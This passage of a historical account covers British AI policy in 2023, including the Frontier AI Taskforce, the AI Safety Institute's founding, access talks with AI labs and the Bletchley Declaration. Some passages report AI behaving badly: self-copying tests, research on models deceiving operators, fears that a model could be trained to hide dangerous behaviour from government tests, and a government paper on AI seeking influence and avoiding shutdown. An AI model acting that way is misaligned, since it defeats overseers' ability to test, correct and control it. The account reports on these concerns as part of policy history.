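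Clifford also said that nobody yet knew how to control these models and that regulation had to be global. Together, these points make a case for government research and an international meeting, and Sunak announced plans for both within a week. Clifford's comments about curing diseases and reaching a carbon-neutral economy got less attention.

The Labour opposition, meanwhile, wanted stricter regulation than the government would offer. Lucy Powell, its digital spokeswoman, wanted developers of advanced AI to need a licence, as makers of medicines and operators of nuclear power do. On 6 June Scully told a technology conference that people should not focus only on a "Terminator-style scenario", though he accepted that badly managed AI could lead to "dystopia". He sounded much more anxious in these remarks, reported in LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*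 (2023), than in his written answer in April.

### The summit announcement

On 7 June, in Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), countries, companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks". They would consider AI in general, "including frontier systems", so the government had not yet limited the summit to frontier AI.

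The third paragraph of the government's press release refers to the extinction statement, saying that "Last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The release does not name the Center for AI Safety or mention the pause letter. The reference is evidence that officials found the extinction statement useful in explaining the summit, but it does not show that the statement led them to hold it. Hassabis and Amodei supplied supportive quotations, but Altman did not.

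Much of the rest was about investment. The government said that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices in May, and that the American software company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. It credited Brexit with letting Britain act faster. The Taskforce's stated purpose, "to help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", was much the same as in April.

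The government also promised that the Foreign Secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. In April the Foreign Office had avoided a question about seeking a pause there. Ministers had now agreed to discuss AI's opportunities and risks at the Council, but not to seek a pause.

Sunak also wanted to persuade Biden to back a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). The government's press release mentions neither proposal.

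In an interview with Sky News that day, Sunak said he would not "get into the business of scaremongering". He gave no estimate of the risk himself but relied on the signatories' authority, pointing out that AI's own creators had compared its risks to nuclear war and pandemics. He said people would "rightly be worried" and that this was why he had been bringing the companies together. LBC quotes him as adding that the risks were "not just existential" but also included misuse.

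At the White House on 8 June, a reporter asked about the "warning letter" from AI leaders and whether governments would handle AI any better than climate change. Sunak replied that the technology was moving faster than people had expected and that the letter "kind of reminded us that we do need to work urgently" (Biden, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). The question and Sunak's opening remarks about a warning "last week" show that he meant the extinction statement.

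This is about as close as Sunak came that month to describing the statement's effect on him. Being reminded of something implies already knowing it, so he was crediting the statement with adding urgency rather than introducing the idea. He was speaking off the cuff beside a president whose support he wanted, so his wording is weak evidence on its own. But it fits the chronology, since he had discussed guardrails with Biden in Hiroshima and existential threats with the labs before the statement came out.

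Biden gave Sunak the endorsement he needed. "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall," he said, after recalling that AI company leaders had told him they too feared the technology might get out of hand. Biden did not endorse a British regulator. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) judged that Sunak had had limited success in presenting Britain as the hub for regulation.

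Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, also wrote at the time that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. He inferred this from the order of public events, but the private events happened in a different order.

### Who proposed the summit

Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a 2024 POLITICO article, credit the lab leaders for the summit. They write that the three chief executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. According to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning. The accounts could both be true if the executives encouraged a plan that No 10 had begun to consider. The joint statement does little to settle the question, since it mentions only "possible avenues for international collaboration".

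Conservative MPs were also pressing for a summit. Churchill reported on 27 May that they wanted Sunak to host one every year to put Britain at the front of the international response. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement three days later, so the statement cannot have been the idea's public starting point. The Lords committee and Boris Johnson had both proposed London summits years before.

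Clifford, whom Sunak later made one of his two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a different kind of explanation on 8 November (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said Sunak had decided "in the summer" to hold a summit because the world was in "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. He said the summit had to happen quickly because neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

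Clifford did not credit either warning or the lab leaders in that explanation. He was speaking a week after the summit and had good reason to present the decision as the Prime Minister's own foresight. His reasoning about investment is still plausible, and it explains the hurry better than a general fear of extinction would. The phrase "in the summer" also suggests a decision around the start of June, after the Downing Street meeting, though people use it loosely.

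The lab leaders probably encouraged Sunak to hold a summit, but it is harder to show that they gave him the idea. They had reasons to like it besides fear of their own technology. Britain's government had just declined to regulate their models, and a summit there would give them seats beside ministers. The extinction statement came too late to have started the discussion but early enough to affect the decision. It also gave Sunak a simple public reason for a summit about safety, whereas MPs had wanted one about British leadership.

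### London Tech Week

Sunak brought these plans together on 12 June in a speech opening London Tech Week, an industry conference. Most of Sunak (2023), *PM London Tech Week speech*, is a pitch to investors. He praised Britain's tax regime, visas and supply of capital, and said he wanted to make Britain "the best country in the world" for technology businesses. He then turned to people's fears, saying that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers ranging from damage to values and freedoms "through to the most extreme risks of all". He concluded that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

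His plan had three parts: safety research in Britain, cooperation abroad and better public services. He announced as part of the first that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The government would use this access to build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and to understand the opportunities and risks. No law required the labs to provide the access, and he did not say whether it included model weights, how early the labs would give it, or what would happen if testing revealed a danger.

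Under the same heading, Sunak said that with the Taskforce's £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". In April the same £100 million had been for infrastructure and public procurement, but he was now presenting all of it as spending on safety. This was a larger departure from the March policy than the summit, because a government can host a meeting without changing what its own staff do.

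On international cooperation, Sunak compared the summit to the UN's climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He did not mention the regulator that ITV News had described, though his wording did not rule one out, and he proposed no domestic regulation. The labs had offered access voluntarily, and the Taskforce, which still had no permanent chair, now had to find people able to use that access.

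## June to November 2023: the Taskforce's money, staff and access to models

On 18 June, six days after Sunak's speech at London Tech Week, the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the music start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual review of the field. In April he had written an essay in the Financial Times urging AI companies to slow down, including Anthropic, in which he owned shares.

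### The essay on "God-like AI"

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) recalled asking a researcher at a London dinner that February how far away AGI was. The researcher said it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. He included himself in this criticism because he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups.

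He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. Nobody had built one or could say when someone would, but he thought it might cause the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". His main evidence was that far more effort went into making AI powerful than into making it safe. Companies were training models with 100 million times as much computing power as ten years earlier. In 2021 he and his co-author had found fewer than 100 people at the main labs working on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

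Hogarth suggested that governments could treat narrow, useful AI systems like new medicines, which companies must put through clinical trials. He suggested they could treat God-like AI like "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities to study them, and which governments have sometimes halted. In a thought experiment he called "the Island", researchers could legally try to build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, and could sell a system outside it only after proving it safe. He cited CERN, where governments run physics research together without a profit motive, as a precedent. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised his milder advice to companies as more investment in alignment, more collaboration and openness to some government oversight.

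Hogarth had also signed the pause letter, calling it "a valuable first step". Sunak put him in charge of the Taskforce two months after Scully gave Parliament reasons to discount that letter, but did not give him the powers that his essay called for. The Taskforce could not stop a company from training a model, and ministers proposed nothing like the Island.

### How the mission changed

In a written answer that mentioned the April funding, Scully listed three aims for the Taskforce: to build capability in foundation models, to secure capabilities "for key use cases", and to make Britain a leader in the models' safety and reliability.

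When the government appointed Hogarth, it put safety first. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised safety research before the summit to inform international "guardrails" such as shared standards. The Taskforce still had an economic purpose. Chloe Smith said it would keep Britain at the forefront of using the technology "to deliver growth and future-proof our economy".

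By 7 September little of the Taskforce's economic purpose was left. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said the Prime Minister had given it the mission of building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The government changed its name from Foundation Model Taskforce on the same day. Hogarth, who wrote the report, said the new name reflected the risks of the most capable systems. A model that approached human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and one good at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats. He argued that a neutral third party had to test for such abilities, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". The words "extinction" and "God-like" do not appear in the report.

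Five days later Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The transcript, *Large language models* (2023), is the best record of how he saw his job. He recalled that Sunak had told him to quickly build a research team that could help the government "get to grips with the appropriate guardrails". Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked whether this meant that the Taskforce now dealt with risks instead of opportunities for Britain. "No, not at all," he replied, calling it "a sequencing challenge". He said he had chosen to start with national security because people at the frontier were already warning about cyber and biological attacks.

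Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former member of the AI Council, told the same hearing that he had convened a group for DSIT to suggest projects for the Taskforce. One of its ideas was to work closely with the teams that run government call centres. The group had no ideas about defence, and Lawrence asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work. His account suggests that part of DSIT had been preparing for the older plan, a programme to improve public services, while Sunak and Hogarth were building a testing team.

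The government soon described the Taskforce's newer purpose as its original one. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, DSIT said that Sunak had launched the Taskforce "in June" to build a team that could evaluate risk. The government had announced it in March and funded it in April. Hogarth also counted the Taskforce's age from his own arrival. That is fair for the research team, which hardly existed before then, but it leaves out the three months when the Taskforce was mainly a plan for growth.

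### Hogarth's shares

Hogarth owned part of several companies that the Taskforce might have to test or hire. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) summarises the agreement about them. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to the department, he sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials had judged out of scope but which became a partner of the Taskforce in autumn 2023.

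The sale prices reflected the shares' value in June 2023, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share what he learned in the job with his business contacts. He stayed at Plural, but withdrew from its investment decisions about companies directly within the Taskforce's scope. The post was unpaid, and he told the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take it.

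These were fairly strict terms, but the public could not see them for over a year. At the September hearing, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, advised publishing them for Hogarth's protection, and he said he would welcome scrutiny once the sales were complete. She then wrote to DSIT, and Munby (2023), the department's most senior official, replied on 19 October that the signed agreement was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. Munby added that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" measures for each holding. The government had said in June that the measures would apply from the start of his role, so at least some seem to have taken longer. DSIT published its register of his interests on 18 October 2024.

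### Reporting lines and the advisory board

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, an unusually direct reporting line for the head of a unit inside a ministry. In June the government had promised him "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. The detailed terms in September were more restrictive. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, Munby was accountable for its spending, and the Treasury applied the same controls as to the rest of the department. Hogarth had the Prime Minister's attention, which can speed up a great deal in Whitehall, but he had no separate budget to spend as he liked.

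Sunak also gave the Taskforce one of his own senior staff, Ollie Ilott, who had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office. Ilott became the Taskforce's director and led its civil servants. He had previously headed the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team during the first year of the pandemic and had worked on Brexit. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the American officer who ran the project to build the atomic bomb. A Prime Minister does not usually release such an official for a minor programme, so the transfer is good evidence that Sunak cared about the Taskforce, whatever his reasons.

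The advisory board included AI researchers and national security officials, two groups that had rarely worked together. The researchers were Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both warnings, and Paul Christiano, an alignment specialist who had led a team at OpenAI. The officials were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to represent people who would use AI or be affected by it at work. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, linked the board to the preparations for the summit.

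Hogarth told the Lords that people with expertise in biological and cyber attacks already worked for the British state, while the companies were trying to judge the same dangers on their own. The board was one way to connect these experts with the companies. Harding objected that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose committee's work led to Britain's rules on embryo research, was a philosopher. She also thought he was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job, and cited Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view.

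### How many researchers

In June DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of it and had paused his doctorate in April to advise Donelan. Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in the field. By his count, the total passed 50 after 11 weeks. At the end of October Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put it at 150 and said the research team's capacity had tripled.

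On 12 September Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce had ten people "with real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professors. DSIT gave a figure of 14 researchers in its written answer, which probably dates from later in the autumn, since the department was using the new name. In *AI Safety Institute*, published in February 2024, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, and planned to have 50 to 60 people by the end of that year.

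The total of 50 years measures the experience of the people the Taskforce had hired, but not how many tests they had run or what they had found. A few senior appointments can raise it considerably, because one professor can add as many years as several people fresh from their doctorates. Hogarth did not define frontier experience or explain how he counted people who kept another job, as some did. Still, if the ten researchers of September accounted for the 50 years, they averaged about five years each, which is respectable in a field where the most capable models were only a few years old.

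Several recruits were well known. Yarin Gal, who headed a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the summit. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on AGI governance. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics and transparency team at Twitter, was to work on social harms. Others had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

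Hogarth said recruitment was hard because the private sector was offering some candidates ten times as much money. In October he wrote that the government could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission". He also found that researchers in California had, without telling him, been encouraging their friends to join. Some recruits did not stay long. By February 2024 Krueger was returning to academic work, and Chowdhury, whose appointment Hogarth had announced in October, was to find "other ways of collaborating" with the institute.

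### The partners

A team this small could not build tests for every danger before November, so the Taskforce also worked with outside organisations. It announced the first of these partnerships in September. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted 11 partners. The two progress reports describe the work of most of them:

| Partner | Work with the Taskforce |
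|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessed risks just beyond the current frontier; had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help |
| Redwood Research and RAND | Contributed to the same work on frontier risks |
| Trail of Bits | Studied how frontier AI could affect cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Lent its two co-founders to develop tests of social effects |
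| Center for AI Safety | Helped the Taskforce to work with other scientists before the summit |
| Apollo Research | Studied how people might lose control of AI systems, including through deception by the models |
| OpenMined | Built software to help governments and researchers do safety research together |

The other three were Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. Together, the partners covered biological and cyber attacks, deception and loss of control. This range was wider than the two examples Hogarth had used to justify the new name, and closer to the concerns of his essay. Most of the partners were small non-profits or specialist firms, so the government was relying on much the same community of researchers that had warned about advanced AI before ministers took up the issue.

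At the Lords hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed the Taskforce but thought the government was paying too much attention to models from three or four companies in California. He wanted similar support for developers of smaller and open models, and said France had put €40 million into open-source development since the Taskforce was set up. Lawrence, who had been advising the government for seven years, was more irritated. He felt that Hogarth's talk of a lack of expertise ignored existing work at universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

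### What happened to the £100 million

The Taskforce kept its original £100 million when its purpose changed. In September Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the DSIT minister who had met Hinton in May, told the Lords that this was the start-up funding for what was now the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Hogarth told the Lords that he was spending the Taskforce's money "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers". Harding remarked that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". When Stowell asked whether it would all go on salaries, Hogarth said he was only describing the first 11 weeks of spending. Ten researchers, even on generous pay, can have used only a very small part of the money by then, so his answer explains little about how he meant to spend the rest. He did say that researchers would build the tools needed to assess risks and, later, apply AI to public services.

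The period the money was meant to cover is also uncertain. Lawrence described it at the hearing as £100 million over five years, or about £20 million a year, and compared it with the roughly £7 billion a year that the national research funding body spends. In November the government promised to continue the Taskforce's funding for 2024–25 "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the need continued. That promise would be odd if the original sum ran to 2028, so ministers may have expected to spend it sooner. They did not say how much the 2024–25 funding was.

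The performance report and financial review in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) break down £13.1 billion of spending by agency and by broad headings such as "Science and Research", but give no separate figure for the Taskforce or AISI. The whole £100 million would have been less than 1 per cent of the total.

The summit cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024). That is equivalent to more than a quarter of the Taskforce's £100 million budget, but the reply does not identify which budget the money came from. Much of the Taskforce's computing power came from elsewhere. A data science team in No 10 helped it to get started, and it was to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol University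 that belonged to the separate AI Research Resource.

Sunak's boast in June about Britain's funding for AI safety was based on the total the government had announced, not on what it had spent. He may still have been right, since few governments were spending anything on AI safety.

### The bargaining over access

Hogarth's researchers needed models to test. Sunak announced in June that the three labs had promised "early or priority access", but a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. The government had agreed the wording with the labs but not the technical details, according to TIME, which published the fullest account of the negotiations.

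The labs could give the Taskforce access to their models in at least three ways. They could hand over a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, which would let the Taskforce run the model, alter it and study how it works inside. They could put a model on secure government computers, where officials could safely ask it about nuclear secrets or the details of biological weapons. Or they could give the testers a link to a model running on the company's own machines. This would be by far the easiest arrangement for the labs, but their staff could then watch what the government was testing.

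In the weeks after the announcement, the government asked for the models' weights. The labs refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if one government received the weights, others would ask for the same, including undemocratic ones. Relations became strained. Officials then concluded that they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface and dropped the request. Some admitted privately that the request had been a mistake.

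Officials had little to bargain with, because the labs' promise of access was voluntary and the most important labs were American or American-owned. They thought it more important to stay on friendly terms with the labs than to press for better access and risk losing what they had. This was reasonable for a team that needed something to test by November, but it meant that the labs largely decided how closely the government could examine them.

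The withdrawal also limited the research the Taskforce could do. In September it was planning work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and researchers cannot do much of that by typing questions and reading the answers. They could still practise on models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, but they could not look inside the most capable models. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments were possible only at the labs and that he would ask for weights again if his team needed them.

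That left the problem of the labs watching the tests. Some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide dangerous behaviour and pass. The two sides eventually settled on a compromise:

- The labs would not keep logs of the government's tests on their servers.
- Individual testers would not have to identify themselves.
- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

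To work within the last condition, the testers used substitutes. They could ask for help with a harmless virus that required the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. Irving reasoned that a model able to design advanced experiments for the harmless virus could also do so for the dangerous one. This seems sound for general skills, though it would not reveal whether a model knew a particular secret. TIME does not mention any way for the government to check that the labs were keeping no logs, so the testers seem to have relied on the companies' word.

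Hogarth's two progress reports give some idea of how long the bargaining lasted. On 7 September he wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be held back. On 30 October, two days before the summit, he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with the companies since June "to secure this world first model access". The June promise had evidently not been enough to give the testers the access they wanted. By February 2024 the testers had begun testing models before release, but access remained voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing.

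### From Taskforce to institute

On 26 October, four months after Hogarth's arrival, Sunak announced that he would make the Taskforce's work permanent by creating an AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government published its plan on 2 November, and the Taskforce became AISI the same day. Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed on, and the research team formed the core of AISI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gives AISI's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

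AISI's three functions were to test advanced AI systems, carry out and support basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The tests were to cover four areas. Testers would look for abilities that could help criminals or attackers, such as knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. They would study effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy, which partly answered Harding's criticism. They would try to break the safeguards developers build into their models. They would also look for signs that people might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

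*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to the Lords committee, gave three reasons for the state to do this work. Companies had no common standard for their safety research. Tests related to national security required very sensitive knowledge and could create legal problems for a private firm. Ministers would also make better policy if they understood the technology. The compromise with the labs weakened the second argument a little, because the testers could not put classified knowledge into a model. They could still use it to choose their questions and judge the answers.

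Donelan stressed that AISI was "not a regulator", and the government limited its role further in the published plan. AISI would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. If its staff found a serious danger, they could warn the developer and ministers, but could not order the developer to do anything. The regulatory policy of March 2023 was still in force, and AISI was meant to inform it.

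The Taskforce's core aims in April had included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capabilities in the technology. Hogarth told the Lords in September that work on opportunities would come after work on risks, but DSIT kept both aims as policy work outside AISI.

At a later hearing of the Lords committee, a government witness wished officials could talk about safety and innovation with equal emphasis. Stowell then commented on the unit's "continual name changes" and asked about the prospects for a British large language model.

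The new institute also depended on the labs for access to their models, as the Taskforce had. The labs had promised the Taskforce access, but in the founding plan DSIT could say only that it would "seek" the same for AISI.

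## The Bletchley summit: its scope, the Declaration and the side agreements

While Hogarth was hiring researchers, Donelan and the Prime Minister's two summit representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, were preparing the meeting that Sunak had announced in June. They began formal talks with other countries and with AI companies in early September. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), lists the five objectives that the government published on 4 September:

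- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for countries to go on working together on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- possible joint research on safety, including tests of what models can do
- a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do around the world

In June the government had said the summit would consider AI in general, "including frontier systems". By September frontier AI was the main subject.

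### The restriction to frontier AI

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), explains the summit's scope. Officials expected models many times more powerful than the existing ones to appear soon, and thought that even the developers sometimes could not predict what such models would do. The two kinds of risk they identified were misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour does not match people's values and intentions. The summit could also cover specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

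They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to bodies already working on them, such as the Council of Europe and the OECD, and within the UK to the white paper. They said they did not mean to play these risks down. This division made sense for a two-day meeting, but relying on the white paper was less convincing. It had given regulators no new powers, so the government was referring people worried about biased hiring software to a policy that Clement-Jones had already called toothless.

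Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to widen the scope weeks before the summit. The government seems to have made some concessions. By late October it was also promising a discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, welcomed the late change, according to Perrigo's TIME report from Bletchley, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023).

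### The guest list and China

Clifford announced in early October that about 100 guests would attend, drawn from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that he gave this limit because Bletchley Park is small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

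For most of October the public could not find out who the guests were. On the 23rd Byline Times (2023) complained that the government had released only a bare programme, with no guest list or expected outcomes. By the 31st the UK government had published a list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that names organisations but not people. It includes 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 universities, academies and civil society organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) pointed out that half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States.

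The list included the organisations behind the two warnings, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The government gave the Future of Life Institute a place at a very small meeting, although in April Scully had offered Parliament reasons to discount the institute's letter. The list also included groups more concerned with AI already in use, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions.

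China was the most disputed guest. Sunak defended the invitation a week before the summit, acknowledging that some people wanted China excluded but not naming them or explaining their reasons. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The guest list included the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

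After China agreed to the Declaration, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree were both wrong. China's agreement showed that the second group was wrong, but the objection to inviting China at all does not depend on whether it would sign a general statement. Sunak partly accommodated that objection in practice, because China did not join the agreement on testing models the next day.

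### The government's risk papers

The UK government published three papers on AI risks about a week before the summit. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) describes them as a general discussion paper, a security assessment based partly on intelligence, and a study of possible futures by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers.

The security assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the least dramatic. Officials considered only the period to 2025 and left out military uses. They expected generative AI to amplify existing threats more than it created new ones, and thought that digital crimes such as hacking and fraud would do the most harm. Terrorists might get help with propaganda and planning, but their need for physical supplies would still limit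 sophisticated attacks. Officials did not list loss of control among the most significant risks. They also saw a risk that "disproportionate public anxiety" might stop people from adopting AI.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* has a section on loss of control, which describes two ways it could happen. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until it becomes very hard for people to take back control of them. A system might also act to gain influence and reduce human control, and the two processes might reinforce each other.

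For the second to happen, a system would need both a disposition to act this way and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions, or from goals that the developers never intended, since more influence makes many different goals easier to achieve. Officials said that preventing unintended goals was an unsolved research problem. They found early signs of the ability, but not enough to pose a significant risk. In one online study, for instance, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with its opinion considerably more often. No existing system could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided. The section calls loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

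The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Their estimates of when AGI might first arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office warned that many of those who predicted it would arrive soon had a commercial interest in the technology. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but said many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

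The Government Office for Science was summarising opinions and attached no number to "highly unlikely". In the security assessment the phrase means a probability of 10 to 20 per cent, which would be alarming if applied to the end of humanity.

The office did its research between April and September 2023, so it started after the pause letter but before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The starting date does not show what prompted the work or whether it covered existential threats from the beginning.

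### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak introduced the papers in a speech at the Royal Society, the national academy of science (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He began with weapons, terrorism and crime, then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could lose control of AI completely. Here he read out the extinction statement in full.

He immediately added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said the consequences would be very serious if it did, and that many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, so leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". In June he had credited the statement with reminding governments to work urgently. Now he used it to justify a whole programme, and he stressed who had signed it.

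The programme did not include a law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said, giving two reasons. Britain believed in innovation and would always have "a presumption to encourage it", and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Only the second reason would weaken as the new AI Safety Institute learned more about the models. Sunak also said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but without a law the institute could see only what the companies chose to show it.

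He hoped the summit would produce both the first international statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. He also argued that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Donelan put the economic case more strongly at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit. According to Perrigo, she told the guests that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities, and that terrifying people too much would keep AI out of hospitals and transport.

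### The text of the Declaration

The governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's benefits and affirms that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It then discusses AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment and justice. It lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters to address, and mentions the danger of deceptive content. It covers these present harms before frontier AI and calls them "critically important", but mostly welcomes work being done on them elsewhere.

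The Declaration then turns to frontier AI, which it defines much as the British government had. It describes the risks as intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that people might lose control of a system whose aims differ from theirs. The signatories are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that makes disinformation worse. The Declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It says that a deeper understanding of these risks, and of possible actions against them, is especially urgent.

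The Bletchley Declaration says that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing and other measures. The governments "encourage" these companies, and everyone else involved, to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. Companies may adjust this openness to the context, which leaves them much freedom to decide what to publish.

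The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They would also each develop risk-based policies, including better tests and more expertise in the public sector, while accepting that "our approaches may differ". They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Britain's white paper, the European Union's AI Act and China's rules could all fit this agenda. The governments also recommended considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, a phrase close to the white paper's language.

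The Declaration is not binding. It sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, creates no body to monitor companies or the signatory governments, and provides no money. The only date it gives is for the governments' next meeting, in 2024.

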